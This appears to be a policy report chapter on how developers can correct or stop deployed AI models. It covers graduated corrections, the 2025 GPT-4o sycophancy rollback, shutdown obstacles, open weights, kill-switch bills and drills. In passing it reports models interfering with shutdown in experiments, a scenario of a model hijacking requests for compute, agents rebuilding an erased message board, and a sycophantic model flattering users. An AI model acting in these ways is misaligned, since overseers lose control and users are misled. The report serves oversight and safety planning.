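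Ways of stopping a model also become harder to set up as more people use it. Before launch, a developer can plan to keep the old version ready to run, reserve the right in its contracts to suspend service, and ask important customers what they would do during an outage. Once thousands of companies have built products on the model, they may refuse new contract terms, and the computers that ran the old version may already be in use for something else.

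### From one account to every copy

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the policy institute IAPS, describes how a developer could respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous. It sorts the responses into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on functions, restrictions on uses, and shutdown. It treats a return to an earlier version mostly as a fallback for customers, but this report's table lists it separately. Except for the GPT-4o figure, the times in the table are rough estimates for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The people named are one sensible arrangement.

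| Correction | Time to take effect | Who can order it | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | Minutes | A trained reviewer | The user, who may be innocent |
| Admit only approved users | Hours, if a list exists | The manager on duty | Everyone not on the list |
| Limit the number of requests | Minutes | The manager on duty | Heavy users |
| Remove a function, such as web browsing | Minutes with a built-in switch, weeks if the model needs retraining | The manager on duty | Customers who rely on that function |
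| Forbid a use, such as running critical equipment | Days or weeks, while customers find a replacement | A senior safety manager | Customers in that field and the people they serve |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | A named executive or deputy | Customers whose products need the new version |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | A named executive or deputy, and sometimes a government | All customers |
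| Cut the power | Minutes at each site | The same executive, together with whoever runs the data centre | All customers, and possibly others who share the machines |

A developer can combine these measures, for instance by closing a model to the public but keeping it running for approved hospitals. This does not always work. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company withdraws its model even from approved customers because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

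Withdrawing a model from only some users also takes preparation. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone in June 2026 because it could not verify its users' nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

The developer should normally choose the narrowest correction that is sure to contain the danger. If nobody knows the cause yet, it is safer to start with a broad correction and relax it later. Another of the paper's scenarios begins at one in the morning, when a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. Once more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory, software cuts off all but a few essential customers, which limits the damage hours before anyone understands the problem. By five o'clock the staff have concluded that a hack has occurred, but they do not know its cause. The executives are asleep,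 so the team leader orders a full shutdown. The staff later find that the model itself was hijacking other people's requests to gain computing power.

The paper also lists permanent measures, such as destroying the model. That is rarely a good first step, because investigators need the model and its records to find out what went wrong.

Developers have since adopted much of this range. OpenAI can filter, restrict or ban individual users, and it returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum says its members commonly intervene in proportion to the concern detected. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) presents the same corrections as a spectrum and adds that they need thresholds, continuous logging and monitoring. The thresholds are the weakest part. SaferAI found that few companies specify when they would pause development. Without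 a threshold, a company has to argue about whether to pause while the emergency is under way.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

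| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished, after about 24 hours |

The update had passed its checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model did well on prepared tests of its abilities and behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no launch test measured sycophancy.

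Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test probably failed because OpenAI judged it by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also added a training reward based on those ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a flattering model would score well in both training and the test. A larger or longer test of the same kind would probably have given the same wrong result.

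OpenAI had also combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. When changes are bundled, a developer that cannot tell which one caused a fault has to roll back all of them.

**How the rollback affects the gate.** For damage that builds up steadily, the loss *L* in the earlier test for a pilot is:

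**L = damage per day × days from launch to reversal**

Suppose a flaw does damage of 200 a day. If the developer takes five days to notice and reverse it, *L* is 1,000, and a pilot of up to ten weeks is justified in the earlier example. If the developer takes one day, *L* is 200 and the limit falls to two weeks. A developer with a fast rollback can therefore launch after less testing. This does not hold for damage that happens immediately. For example, returning to the old GPT-4o did not help a person who had already acted on bad advice.

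A rollback depends just as much on the gate. OpenAI could roll back because it had a previous version that people had already relied on without this problem. If a developer keeps poor records of what it approved, it may restore the old model with the wrong instructions or filters. The next update can also bring the fault back unless the developer adds a test for it.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance, which probably made it harder for users to connect the strange answers with a new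 version.

OpenAI seems to have kept its promise to block launches over behaviour. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because of deception and a failure to stay within assigned tasks.

### What gets in the way of stopping

OpenAI needed a day to replace one model with another that did nearly the same job. Stopping a model without a replacement is harder, mainly because people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither model had been available long enough for developers to build many products on it. They worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more customers rely on them, and warn that a shutdown could cause deaths in some industries.

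Under the earlier rule for acting under uncertainty, *q > c/L*, dependence on a model delays the decision to shut it down. Suppose a fault would cause a loss of 1,000. If a shutdown costs 10, it is worthwhile once the probability of the fault exceeds 1%. If hospitals, banks and public offices rely on the model and a shutdown costs 200, the developer should wait until the probability exceeds 20%. Preparing customers with a fallback that reduces the cost to 50 lowers the threshold to 5%, which makes it reasonable to stop a dangerous model sooner.

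Contracts can discourage developers from keeping a model offline. If a service agreement promises 99.9% availability, each extra day offline may cost the developer money. The paper recommends exceptions for emergencies, so that a penalty clause does not push a company into restarting a dangerous model.

**Copies at cloud partners.** A developer may have given other companies the weights to run on their own servers. Switching off the developer's own computers does not stop those copies, so the developer needs a record of every host, a contract that obliges each one to stop on request, and a contact at each who can be reached at any hour. If each of five hosts has a 95% chance of stopping within an hour of the request, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is about 77%.

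**Agents in the middle of tasks.** An agent that stops halfway through a job may have taken money from one account without paying it into another, or moved half of a database. For an ordinary rollback, the developer can refuse new tasks and let the current ones reach a safe point. If the agent is attacking something, the developer should immediately cut its network access and cancel its passwords and keys before looking at the unfinished work. Programs the agent started on other machines may keep running after the model has stopped, so staff also have to search for those.

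The paper distinguishes containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which removes its cause. Restarting a system before remediation can let the harm return. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff accidentally erased the agents' message board but did not remove its cause, and the agents soon had another.

In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the controls that stop a model should run on systems it cannot reach.

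**Stolen weights.** A developer cannot switch off a copy of its model on a thief's computer, but it can warn the authorities and potential victims, and help defenders prepare for what the model can do. A theft can also affect other companies. In the scenario where a company withdraws its model from everyone, attackers use another developer's leaked model to find ways around the company's filters.

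### Open weights cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of them, just as it would if they were stolen. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer can remove its own download page, ask other websites to do the same and publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the old version can keep using it.

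The number of days until reversal in the formula for *L* then has no upper limit. A developer should therefore finish its controls before it publishes the weights, and count only those that will still work afterwards. Account bans, monitoring and filters on the developer's servers do not come with the download. Refusal training stays in the downloaded model, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it.

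Removing dangerous material from the training data may last longer, because the model never learns it. But this also removes some legitimate uses, and the forum notes that people can supply the missing knowledge later. Tests before an open release should therefore measure the most dangerous version that a skilled recipient could make, with refusals trained away and the missing information added. If that version crosses a capability threshold for severe harm, the developer can't correct the release decision at a later stage.

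Supporters of openness reply that being unable to recall a model is one of the main benefits of releasing it openly. A company that changes its prices, closes down or gives in to government pressure cannot take the model away from people who already have it. The sudden loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports this point, since a hospital with its own copy of an open model could have used it as a fallback during the outage. Supporters can also argue that withholding a model achieves little if equally capable ones are already public.

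This is a good argument for publishing models whose worst likely misuse is tolerable. It does not justify publishing a model that gives many people serious help with a biological weapon, because attackers would keep permanent access to the model just as a hospital would. The more damage a model could do, the more evidence should be required before release, though this need not be a heavy burden for most smaller models.

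### Laws that would require a way to stop

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have barred developers from training a covered model until they had a way to shut it down. It defined a "full shutdown" as ending the model's training and the operation of all copies and modified versions that the developer controls. The developer would also have had to describe in detail when it would order a full shutdown, and to consider whether one would disrupt critical infrastructure. The duty would not have covered published weights on other people's computers, because the developer does not control them.

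The bill would also have required the owners of large computing clusters to be able to shut down resources that a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis. This would have provided a second way to stop a training run if the developer failed to act.

Newsom agreed in his veto message that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. In 2025, the committee's analysis of the narrower SB 53, *SB 53* (2025), proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model, but expressly did not propose requiring them to have that ability.

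After the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom issued an order in September that revived parts of the vetoed bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists four experts who will advise on the order. The proposals they are considering include an emergency shutoff for frontier models.

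Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the federal *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off users' access or suspend particular accounts. The department would have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", with measures ranging from slowing the service to switching to a backup system or an earlier version. That phrase closely follows the wording of the IAPS paper. In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before its current session ended.

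The department could order a shutdown only after deciding that a covered incident had occurred. These incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and a loss of control. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to court. The company would have to preserve the weights and records so investigators could study the model.

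Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it unclear who may use a kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. The federal bill specifies fairly well who may use one, but its definition of an incident is both too broad and too narrow. A single agent that pursues an unintended goal by ignoring an instruction in a "high-stakes context" could count as a loss of control. Yet the definition excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face break-in did not count because it began in an evaluation.

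The penalty may also be too small. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, but a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day. The government would probably need a court order to make such a company obey.

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that governments need their own switch because they have no infrastructure for stopping several companies' models at once in an emergency. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues against one. A central switch would be an attractive target, since anyone who gained control of it could interrupt every service that used the models. Requiring two officials to confirm an order would reduce that danger, and each company could keep control of the technical mechanisms.

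### Drills and fallback models

The federal bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, but its text does not require them to practise doing so. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff on the response plan for likely or especially serious events, and for unforeseen behaviour.

A useful drill has to change something in the real service. A developer could move 1% of its traffic to the earlier version without telling the team on call, measure how long the move takes, and then repeat it with a larger share at a quiet hour. The drill should include the cloud partners, some agents with unfinished tasks, and a manager who cannot be reached. If drills raised the reliability of each of the five hosts in the earlier example from 95% to 99%, the chance that all of them would stop on time would rise from 77% to 95%. One successful drill is weak evidence of reliability,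 since even 20 in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Customers also need to practise. The paper suggests that developers and safety-critical customers agree in advance on a fallback, such as continued access for approved users, an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. The contract should require such a plan. A call centre that has replaced 90% of its staff cannot quickly return to human operators, so it must keep enough trained staff or accept slower service for its most urgent cases. For some uses, such as a decision to launch nuclear weapons, the paper suggests that limiting AI from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

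An earlier model is usually the easiest fallback, but it may have the same fault. In the scenario about hijacked requests, the company does not restore any older version until it knows whether that version could behave the same way. A customer that cannot tolerate an outage should therefore also have a fallback from another developer. It should test whether that developer could handle the extra traffic if thousands of other customers switched on the same day.
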